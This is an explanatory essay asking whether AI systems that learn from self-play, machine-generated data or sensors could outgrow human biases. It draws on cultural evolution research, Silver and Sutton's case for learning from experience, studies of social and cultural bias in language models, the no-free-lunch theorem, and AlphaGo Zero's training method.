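# Whether AI that learns from self-play, machine-generated data and sensors could outgrow human biases and cultural limits

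## The argument that AI need not inherit the limits of human culture

People learn most of what they know from other people's example, teaching and writing, rather than finding it out for themselves. This is called cultural transmission. It lets a child learn in a few years what took many generations to work out, but it also passes on their mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from people too, because developers train them to predict the next words in enormous collections of human text. Some researchers argue that other kinds of AI need not inherit human errors, because they could learn by playing against themselves, from machine-generated data, or from cameras and instruments. On this view, a system that learns nothing from people may arrive at ways of thinking that no human tradition has found.

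### How culture keeps knowledge and keeps mistakes

This argument's account of human learning comes from the study of cultural evolution. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, in which people learn skills and beliefs from parents, teachers and peers, alter some of them, and pass the result on. If people copy an improvement accurately, it lasts long enough for somebody to improve on it; otherwise it dies with its inventor and the next generation starts again. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this accumulation of improvements to a ratchet, which turns forward but cannot slip back. Practices that build up in this way, known as cumulative culture, can become far more elaborate than anything one person could invent in a lifetime.

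The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukanoan women in Colombia prepare bitter manioc, a staple Amazonian root crop containing compounds that release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but it would still allow slow poisoning, with symptoms that appear only after years. A cook who experimented would therefore wrongly conclude that she could skip most of the work. Following her mother's method protects her family from this harm, which they would be unlikely to trace to its cause.

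In anatomy, copying had the opposite effect and preserved an error. The physician Galen, who dissected animals in the second century, taught that the human lower jaw consists of two bones, although in adults it is one. European medical teachers repeated the claim until Andreas Vesalius, who had examined human skeletons, corrected it in 1543. Medieval anatomists and Tukanoan cooks preparing manioc both followed their teachers, and neither could tell from the lesson alone whether the tradition deserved trust.

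### From the Congo Basin to the Go board

Gul Deniz Salali, an evolutionary anthropologist at University College London, applied this account to machines in *What Do Machine Learning and Hunter-Gatherer Children Have in Common?*, an essay for Scientific American's former blog network. She probably wrote it in 2018 or 2019, because she refers to the previous year's version of a Go program that had also taught itself chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

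Salali does her fieldwork among the Mbendjele, hunter-gatherers whose children begin to use knives, look after infants and gather wild plants as early as age three. Adults give little direct instruction, and teaching made up 6 percent of the learning episodes that Salali and her colleagues observed. Adults hand a child a tool, watch without interfering, and let the child adjust to the results. Salali likens this kind of learning to that of a neural network, which improves from an input and feedback on its output.

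Human Go players, she writes, have built their strategies on 3,000 years of accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead started from scratch and learned by playing against itself. In her account, it became the best player in the world because it was free of that knowledge. She concludes that the new algorithms can surpass human culture because they are "not restricted by the legacies of our cultural history".

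Mbendjele toddlers and AlphaGo Zero are less alike than the comparison suggests. The toddlers get little teaching, but much of their learning is copying, which is the plainest form of cultural transmission. Salali herself describes a thirteen-month-old who plays with a machete because she sees people use machetes every day. The child does explore, but with tools her culture has made and among companions who already know how to use them, whereas AlphaGo Zero had nobody to copy. The essay's conclusion rests entirely on this difference, so the resemblance described in its first half, that both learn through practice and feedback, does little to support it. The conclusion also moves from a board game, where a failed trial does no harm and every trial ends in a clear result, to human culture at large. Salali does not defend this step at length, and most of the Scientific American essay is about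 how to raise curious children.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

AlphaGo Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system produces its training data by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. A prior is what a learner treats as likely before it sees the data at hand. A Go player who dismisses a move without calculating is relying on a prior, and if she got it from her teachers, it is an inherited one. A machine acquires a human prior when it takes an expectation, a concept or a habitual method from human data or from its human designers.

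David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the method's founders, set out the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They write that most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be. They add that progress from imitating human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they offer no measurement of it. They also argue that new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from the existing human record, so no amount of data from it would contain them.

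They imagine an agent trained on human thought and expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have reasoned in theistic terms, from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that cannot do the same, they argue, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is. If human judges score an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent also cannot learn a strategy whose merit the judges fail to see. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (2026) gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match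 between AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved a key to AlphaGo's win. Kahn suggests that human raters might have marked it down.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is data from an agent's own interaction with its environment. Unlike a fixed collection, this data gets better as the agent does, because a stronger agent runs into harder and more informative situations. They want agents that learn continually over years, act through instruments as well as conversation, get their rewards from the environment, and plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect a self-taught system to find others. They concede that people may find such systems harder to interpret.

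Their best evidence outside board games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proving system that checks each step. In 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can add to human knowledge through experience, but poor evidence that it can do without that knowledge. AlphaProof started from human proofs and, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, also incorporated a pre-trained language model.

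Silver and Sutton make both a cautious and a stronger claim about the limits of imitation. Early in their paper, they write that imitation in isolation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Later they write, without qualification, that agents in the human-centred paradigm cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The cautious claim is easier to defend. No single person knows more than a small fraction of what people have written, so a system that imitates all of it may connect things that nobody had connected, and so outdo every one of its sources. But it cannot discover through imitation alone that what people have written is wrong.

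Silver has since become more definite. In the abstract of his Cambridge lecture *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) called the transition to experience "inevitable". But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think that language models can go a long way. The same outlet's article on the 2025 paper contains a more specific objection. Reinforcement learning has succeeded in board games and certain mathematical tasks, but it is much less clear how those successes carry over to problems without a right or wrong answer. Silver and Sutton partly concede this. They say the earlier generation of self-taught programs never crossed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world, but they believe that agents with richer actions and rewards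 now can.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. A person familiar with his thinking told Kahn that the company aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". (Superintelligence here means AI smarter than any human, and possibly than all of humanity.) Silver had explained his motive on a podcast in 2025, saying that language models are powerful but constrained by what humans know, and that going further will take systems that work things out for themselves.

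So far the company has shown that it can attract money, computing power and people. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round up to then (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In June it chose Google Cloud to provide computing power on a new generation of Nvidia chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described it then as a company with "grand ambitions and no product". News came in September that six people had joined with the title of cofounder. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. The company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further.

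The company's valuation reflects what investors expect and is not evidence of what a self-taught system can discover. Silver's earlier programs are good evidence within their domain, but the company's claim concerns "all knowledge". The programs he is best known for worked on games and formal proofs, where a machine can determine who won or whether a proof is correct.

### Four premises

Between Salali's remark about cultural legacies and a machine that surpasses human thought lie several claims that people tend to run together. The argument needs all of these:

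- *The restriction premise*: what a culture hands down limits what its members learn.
- *The independence premise*: a system that learns from self-play, machine-generated data or sensors does not inherit those limits.
- *The divergence premise*: the concepts and methods of such a system will therefore move away from human ones.
- *The improvement premise*: where they move away they will be less biased and less limited, and not merely different.

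For the argument to work, the restriction premise has to mean that a learner would get further by leaving the tradition behind. If it meant only that traditions contain gaps and errors, nobody would dispute it, but it would do little to support the argument. The stronger claim would be weakened if people regularly overturned what their teachers had told them while using the rest of what they had learned, and weakened further if capable people who lacked a tradition did worse than ordinary people who had it.

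The independence premise fails wherever an investigator can trace a system's concept, habit or error back to people, even though its training included no human examples. People choose the task, the reward, the design of the network and the position of the sensor. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, taught itself from "nothing but the rules", as Stanciuc puts it, but the rules of Go are a human invention. (Some accounts wrongly say that AlphaZero did not know the rules either, confusing it with a later program, MuZero.) Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of its experience. At a meeting in Heidelberg in 2025, Silver illustrated learning from experience with a film of a baby picking up and putting down toys, which presumably came from other people.

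Machine-generated data raises the same difficulty more sharply, because the machine that wrote the data may itself have learned from people. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, regard synthetic data as "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investment firm's introduction to an interview with them. They want agents to learn from the world directly. The independence premise, when applied to machine-generated data, therefore lacks the support of one of the most prominent advocates of learning from experience.

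A system could fully satisfy the independence premise and still refute the divergence premise if, without human examples, it kept arriving at concepts people already had. One might expect this in a domain with few good answers. Strange behaviour is weaker evidence for divergence than it seems, because a program can make a move no master would consider for a reason any master would accept once shown it.

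Testing the improvement premise requires an outside check, a signal that does not depend on the system's own evaluation, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or a measurement. The premise fails if a system that departs from human practice scores worse on such a check. It also fails, at least in part, if the system scores well on average but breaks down in situations that a competent person would handle easily. Without an outside check, nobody can show that a departure from human practice is an improvement.

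One premise can hold without the others. A program that outplays every human may owe its strength to more practice than any human lifetime allows. Its victories would then support the improvement premise for that game, but they would not show whether tradition had been holding human players back. To tell whether the strength came from the amount of practice or from freedom from tradition, an experimenter would have to train otherwise identical systems on the same budget, one with human examples and one without.

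### Does culture limit what people learn?

There is real evidence for the restriction premise. Galen's error about the human jawbone lasted for more than thirteen centuries, even though people could have checked it by examining jaws. The professional commentators on move 37 had trained all their lives in the best Go tradition in existence, and that training led them to misjudge the most important move of the game. In both cases, experts inherited a confident wrong answer rather than just a gap in their knowledge, which gave them a reason to stop looking.

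Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to show how an agent inherits the errors of its age, but that history fits poorly with the strong form of the premise. It also shows people using inherited tools to correct inherited errors. Newton had Greek geometry and the observations of earlier astronomers. The physicists who replaced his mechanics at the atomic scale had all learned it first, and engineers still use it. A tradition may be slow to correct itself, but if it supplies the means to do so, it is hard to call it a fixed limit.

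Henrich's cases of lost explorers weaken the argument more. In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for a very long time. The Yandruwandha made flour from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and their way of preparing it seems to have removed most of the danger. The explorers knew of the flour and found the plant, but left out steps whose purpose they could not see. They ate nardoo daily and grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was alive when a search party arrived. Henrich compares this with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s, whose crews died around King William Island, where Inuit families raised children. The explorers were healthy adults with every incentive to find things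 out, but they lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over centuries.

These men had plenty of culture, but it suited a different place, and some of it (confidence in their own supplies, reluctance to live as the locals did) probably made matters worse. A defender of the restriction premise can fairly object that their case doesn't show what happens to a learner without culture. But a person free of British habits and equally ignorant of nardoo would still have faced the same enzyme in the plant, and individual trial and error would not have solved that problem before the food ran out.

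A learner that starts without human knowledge has to rediscover the useful parts through trial and error, and the difficulty of doing so varies enormously from one domain to another. For every human proof that AlphaProof started with, it generated about a thousand of its own, which is practical when each trial is a computation. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports the concerns of physicists on a panel with Silver about using the method in physical experiments. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. A reinforcement learner could in principle learn to do this by trial and error, but one wrong setting would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that trial and error works well when experiments are fast and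 practically free, which experiments on a physical system never are. He added that particle physics already has theories that predict some quantities to several decimal places, so an AI that tried to replace them from scratch would have a very long way to go before it contributed anything new. He thought the flow of the atmosphere was a better target because existing theory is less helpful there. Silver agreed that the method is suited to settings where mistakes have small consequences.

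Delay makes learning from experience even harder. The harm from badly prepared manioc appears years after the meal, and a learner that depends on rewards has to work out which of its thousands of earlier actions caused it. Silver and Sutton want agents that can learn over such long periods, but they say researchers still need to develop better methods for learning from long, unfinished streams of experience. They also accept that more computing power can't speed up a drug trial, and they welcome this because it would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

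Simulators make trials cheaper and safer, but people write them from the physics, chemistry and biology they have inherited from their culture, so an agent that learns in one also inherits the errors in that science. Sutton and Javed raise a similar concern in their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs constant correction. Outside games and formal mathematics, then, a machine faces a trade-off. Simulated trials can reveal only what follows from the theory built into the simulator, so finding where that theory is wrong requires slower, more expensive trials in the world.

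Machines have one advantage that Burke and Wills lacked. Engineers can copy what one system has learned into another exactly, so each discovery has to be made only once. This makes learning from scratch easier, perhaps much easier. But the copied knowledge is also a new tradition, passed on more faithfully than any human one, and it can preserve a mistake just as well for as long as nobody checks.

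The restriction premise is right that particular traditions contain particular errors, but wrong that learners are better off without those traditions. Kahn reports that purists such as Silver want AI to discard human knowledge and work from first principles. The 2025 paper supports a milder goal, an agent that can "test its inherited assumptions against reality", which requires the agent to have inherited some. AlphaGo's move 37, the favourite example of machine originality, also fits the milder goal better, because the version that played it was first trained on the games of human experts. DeepMind removed those games from the training only in the following year.

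## What "bias" means, and why no learner is without it

The word "bias" has at least four meanings that matter here. Social prejudice is an unfair expectation about people because of the group they belong to. Errors of judgement are predictable mistakes in reasoning, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. The accidental limits of a tradition are the answers its members never consider because nobody taught them to. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. A machine might avoid the prejudices, errors and limits it would have picked up from people, but without inductive bias it could not learn anything beyond the examples it had seen.

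The review article *AI biases as asymmetries* uses a single broad definition of bias as any asymmetry, which covers both the over-representation of certain cultures in web text and the design features that let a language model generalise. The definition is consistent, but it makes it easy to wrongly infer "this machine has no bias" from "this machine has no racial prejudice", when only the claim about prejudice could be true of a machine that learns.

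### Prejudice

In the early 2000s the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers, who replied more often to applicants with names like Emily and Greg than to equally qualified ones with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4. They had the model write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for a secretarial job and the other for an executive job, and it tended to pick the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Yet GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of prejudice, correctly choosing "not enough info" 98 percent of the time when a question gave too little information to answer.

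Bai and colleagues also asked models to pair words with social groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", a more extreme result than people tend to produce. Across eight models, they found 19 of the 21 stereotypes they looked for. They ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. But the larger models tended to make more biased associations, so there is little reason to think that size alone removes the bias.

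Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan had already traced such associations to ordinary text in 2017. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Their test, described in *Bias in AI systems*, measures whether, for example, male names lie closer to words about careers than female names do. They found prejudices familiar from psychology along with harmless preferences, such as flowers over insects. A program that learns from text picks up both in the same way. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have learned only to predict text, produced sentences that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders,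 but only some of the models that developers had trained further did so.

A system that never read human text would not acquire these particular prejudices, but it could develop others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models allocate tasks among invented groups with no relevant differences. The models came to reserve different tasks for different groups, less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models were worse. In people, this pattern comes from exploring too little: someone has early luck with a member of one group, keeps choosing that group, and never collects the evidence that would correct the impression. The models may have absorbed some of this habit from text, so the experiment is not a clean test of learning without people. But any learner that has to choose between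 trying something new and repeating what worked can fall into this pattern without a human example. Explicitly rewarding exploration reliably reduced the unfairness, while most of the other remedies had little effect.

### Errors of judgement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of people and asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates, although they could see that the number was irrelevant.

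Language models also make errors that psychologists first described in people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied social proof, the tendency to choose something because others have chosen it. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen followed reports of other people's behaviour even when those reports clearly did not reveal what the people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih attribute this to mimicry and suggest that scientific papers about human biases can produce those biases in models.

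A system trained by self-play has no psychology papers to imitate, so it would avoid that cause of bias, but it might not avoid others. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people anchor because they start from a number at hand and stop adjusting too soon. A machine with limited computation also has to stop adjusting at some point, so it might anchor too.

### Cultural slant in language models

The professional commentators who misjudged AlphaGo's move 37 were limited by their tradition. In machines, researchers have mostly studied a related problem, the slant of language models towards the values of a few rich countries. Questions such as whether a grown daughter should follow her parents' wishes about marriage have no agreed answer to check against, so the studies measure how far a model's answers are from the opinions of some population. The slant becomes a limit when a model gives everybody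 the answer of one culture.

In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with nationally representative data from the Integrated Values Surveys. The models' values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Newer models lean the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 on ten personal dilemmas in seven languages and compared 840 answers with the World Values Survey for ten countries. On the study's scale, the answers were more individualist than the local population by 0.76 on average and by 1.85 in Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the answers were less individualist than the population, by 0.43, because the models reproduced a traditional stereotype of the country instead of its present values.

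Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire that scores populations on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power, and compared the results with the scores of six countries. When the instructions mentioned no culture, five models came closest to the United States. Two of the five were from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and their scores differed from China's by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) (WEIRD stands for "Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic") also places DeepSeek-V3 closer to the United States than to China under all six prompting methods. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's slant reflects its training data rather than its country of origin. But training data can hardly explain why GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to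 Iran, so their method probably also measures a good deal of noise.

A study in *Nature*, reported in Fortune by Osmonbekov (2026), gives more direct evidence that training text matters. It found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered training data and could influence models' answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

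Researchers disagree about whether the language of a question shifts a model's values more generally. According to MIT Sloan, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE emphasised interdependence in Chinese and independence in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that this study used only 4 to 12 items per task. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items in each main experiment and found that language made almost no difference. They wrote their own items because the originals were unpublished, and they required the models to justify every answer, so the two studies are not strictly comparable.

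*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about all such figures. The researchers tested twenty models on scenarios with two defensible choices and found that changing the framing could shift scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, although the ranking of the models held. Only three of the fourteen earlier tests they reviewed reported any statistics on reliability. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is more individualist than another than that a model's values match a particular country's. Still, the lean towards individualist, Western answers recurs across different questionnaires and generations of models, which would be surprising if it came only from the wording of the questions.

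### Why a learner needs inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise. He defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than how well each agrees with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quoted and broadened this definition in 1995.

Take a lamp and three switches, A, B and C. Each switch is up or down, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. A rule for the lamp assigns "lit" or "dark" to each setting, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen six of the settings, and the lamp was lit whenever A was up and dark whenever A was down. The two it has not seen are those in which B and C are both up. Four of the 256 rules still fit:

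| Rule | A, B and C all up | A down, B and C up |
|---|---|---|
| Lit when A is up | lit | dark |
| Lit when A is up, or when B and C both are | lit | lit |
| Lit when A is up, unless B and C both are | dark | dark |
| Lit when A is up, but the reverse if B and C both are | dark | lit |

Each unseen setting is lit under exactly two of the four rules, so the observations favour neither answer. Seeing a seventh setting would not help with the eighth, because two rules would remain, one for each answer. However many switches there are, every rule that fits the data can be changed on any one unseen setting and still fit equally well. A learner that treats all rules alike can therefore remember what it has seen but cannot predict anything else. With twenty switches, it would have to see every one of over a million settings to learn the rule.

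Most people would pick the first rule because it is the simplest, and that preference is an inductive bias. An electrician who knew that B and C formed a second path for the current would pick the second rule, which also fits all six observations. A program that can only represent rules about a single switch would pick the first because it cannot express the other three. This bias comes from the program's design, so it would exist even if the program had never seen a human example.

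### No free lunch

Wolpert extended this result to whole learning algorithms in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In the simplest version, the data contain no noise and an algorithm's score is the share of wrong answers it gives on cases outside the training data. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all algorithms have the same average score. For yes/no questions, half their answers are wrong on average.

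The lamp illustrates why. Suppose a learner follows the first rule and guesses "lit" for the first unseen setting and "dark" for the second. It would get two, one, one or no answers right, depending on which of the four remaining rules is true, for an average of one out of two. A learner that made the opposite guesses would have the same average. The theorem, which became known as the "no free lunch" theorem, also covers cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms in which a researcher holds back part of the data and keeps the algorithm that predicts it best. On Wolpert's assumption, a researcher who kept the algorithm that predicted it worst would do just as well on average.

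The assumption that all worlds are equally likely is extreme, though it may sound neutral. It means that the lamp's behaviour in six settings has no bearing on the other two, as if a separate coin toss decided each one. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the underlying worry to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that past experience gives us no reason to infer anything about what we have not yet experienced. Wolpert's result shows what follows if a learner assumes no connection between the two, but it does not prove that assumption true.

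A system can therefore exchange human biases for others but cannot be free of bias. Even with perfect data, a learner would need some preference among the rules that fit. Instruments also have biases of their own, and models that learn from other models can amplify the biases they receive. So a defender of the improvement premise has to argue that a self-taught system's biases suit the world better than the human ones they replace.

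### The world is structured

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues accept Wolpert's proof but reject its assumption as a description of real data. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million alternating ones and zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance that one can be shortened by ten bits or more is at most 1 in 512. Goldblum and colleagues compressed real datasets far more than would be likely by chance, so the worlds scientists and engineers deal with are very unlike typical members of Wolpert's collection.

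They also found that neural networks have a matching preference for simplicity. Even untrained language models with random settings favoured simple sequences. Networks designed for images did better than chance on tables of flight delays that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. A preference for simple rules therefore seems to be a good bias in many fields, and a machine can have it without reading anything people wrote.

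A learner can also use experience to choose its biases. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed that a program should extend the language it uses to express concepts, since a fixed language may be unable to describe what the program needs to learn. Gordon and desJardins later treated the choice of bias as a search that a program could carry out. Goldblum and colleagues report that cross-validation can be used to choose among many algorithms with little risk of picking one that only happened to fit the held-back data.

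But selection also requires a bias. Cross-validation works only if future cases resemble those the researcher held back. How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. The fourth rule about the lamp would be as short as the first in a language with a single word for "lit when A is up, but the reverse if B and C both are". The choice of language matters less when there is plenty of data, but a learner with six observations depends on it heavily. A self-taught machine would therefore still have biases, but it could find better ones than ours, provided that it starts with something adequate and gets enough feedback from the world.

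### Human priors in a video game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people gain from the expectations they bring to a new task. The researchers built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, takes a key and reaches a door. They told players nothing about the goal. The researchers then changed the game's appearance or controls but kept its underlying structure, reward and shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people for each version.

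| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
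| Ladders require a zigzag sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| The whole picture is rotated by 90 degrees | about 3 minutes |
| The arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| All visual clues about objects are hidden | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

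Some of these priors are plainly cultural, since a person has to learn that keys open doors. Others appear very early. Infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the earlier a child acquires a prior, the more it matters in the game. The completion times support this only loosely, because some versions of the game added a further change to an earlier version. Replacing the objects with blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and adding decoys to those blocks added another 3.4 minutes. The effects of these two changes therefore differ by less than the total times of 4.3 and 7.7 minutes do.

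The full game was too large for the reinforcement learning agents of 2018, so the researchers tested them on smaller ones. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, while an agent with a bonus for curiosity needed about 4 million. When the researchers replaced the pictures with unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million. In a related test, a standard method was still far from a solution after 10 million steps.

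In further tests, the agent's performance did not change significantly when the researchers hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the clues to where the figure could walk and climb. (These averages include only successful runs.) But when similar things no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which detects the same patterns in every part of an image. People had built a prior about visual similarity into the network, so the agent had that prior even though it had learned from no human player.

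Human priors can also do harm. In another game with a robot and a princess, the researchers hid extra rewards in the empty space. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. That assumption saves time in many games that people design, but the researchers designed this one to penalize it.

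## What self-play in board games found without human examples

Players have spent centuries testing their expectations about Go and chess against determined opponents, and nobody designed either game to penalise those expectations. If a program found better moves without seeing any human games, that would therefore be strong evidence that tradition can hold people back. Most of the evidence comes from DeepMind, which built the best-known programs of this kind and later studied what they had learned.

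### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers discouraged this so early in a game because it gives the opponent secure territory along the side in return for influence over the centre, which is harder to measure. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

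This version of AlphaGo started from human games. One of its networks learned to predict experts' moves, then improved through self-play. Another learned from the program's own games to estimate who would win. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook with a preface from 2020, reports that commentators described some of AlphaGo's surprising moves as beautiful and creative.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

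DeepMind (2017) justified doing without human games by arguing that expert knowledge can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggest that human data may limit how well systems that learn from it can perform.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes the current position and recent moves as input. It outputs a list of probabilities, **p**, one for each possible move, and a value, v, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before training, the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random, so both outputs are useless.

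The program does not simply play the most probable move. It runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. For each move it keeps the network's probability P, a count N of how often it has explored the move, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached that way. On each pass through the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

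Here k is a constant that controls how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is larger for moves with a high probability, but it shrinks as the program explores a move, so the program also tries moves it has explored less. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates N and Q for every move that led there.

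Suppose k is 1 and the program has made 25 visits to two moves. The first has a probability of 0.6, 24 visits and an average value of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 5/25 = 0.22. The second has a probability of 0.1, one visit and an average value of 0, so it scores 0 + 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.25. The program explores the second move next. If the positions that follow look good, the move's average value, Q, rises and the program keeps returning to it, however low its initial probability was. This kind of search can therefore override a learned preference, including one that an earlier AlphaGo learned from human games.

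After 1,600 passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, **π**. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves in proportion to their visits to keep the games varied, then plays the most visited move from there on. It adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search so that it may try any legal move. Because **π** reflects what happened further down the tree, its most probable moves are usually much stronger than those of **p**.

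When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position with its **π** and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)<sup>2</sup> − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>

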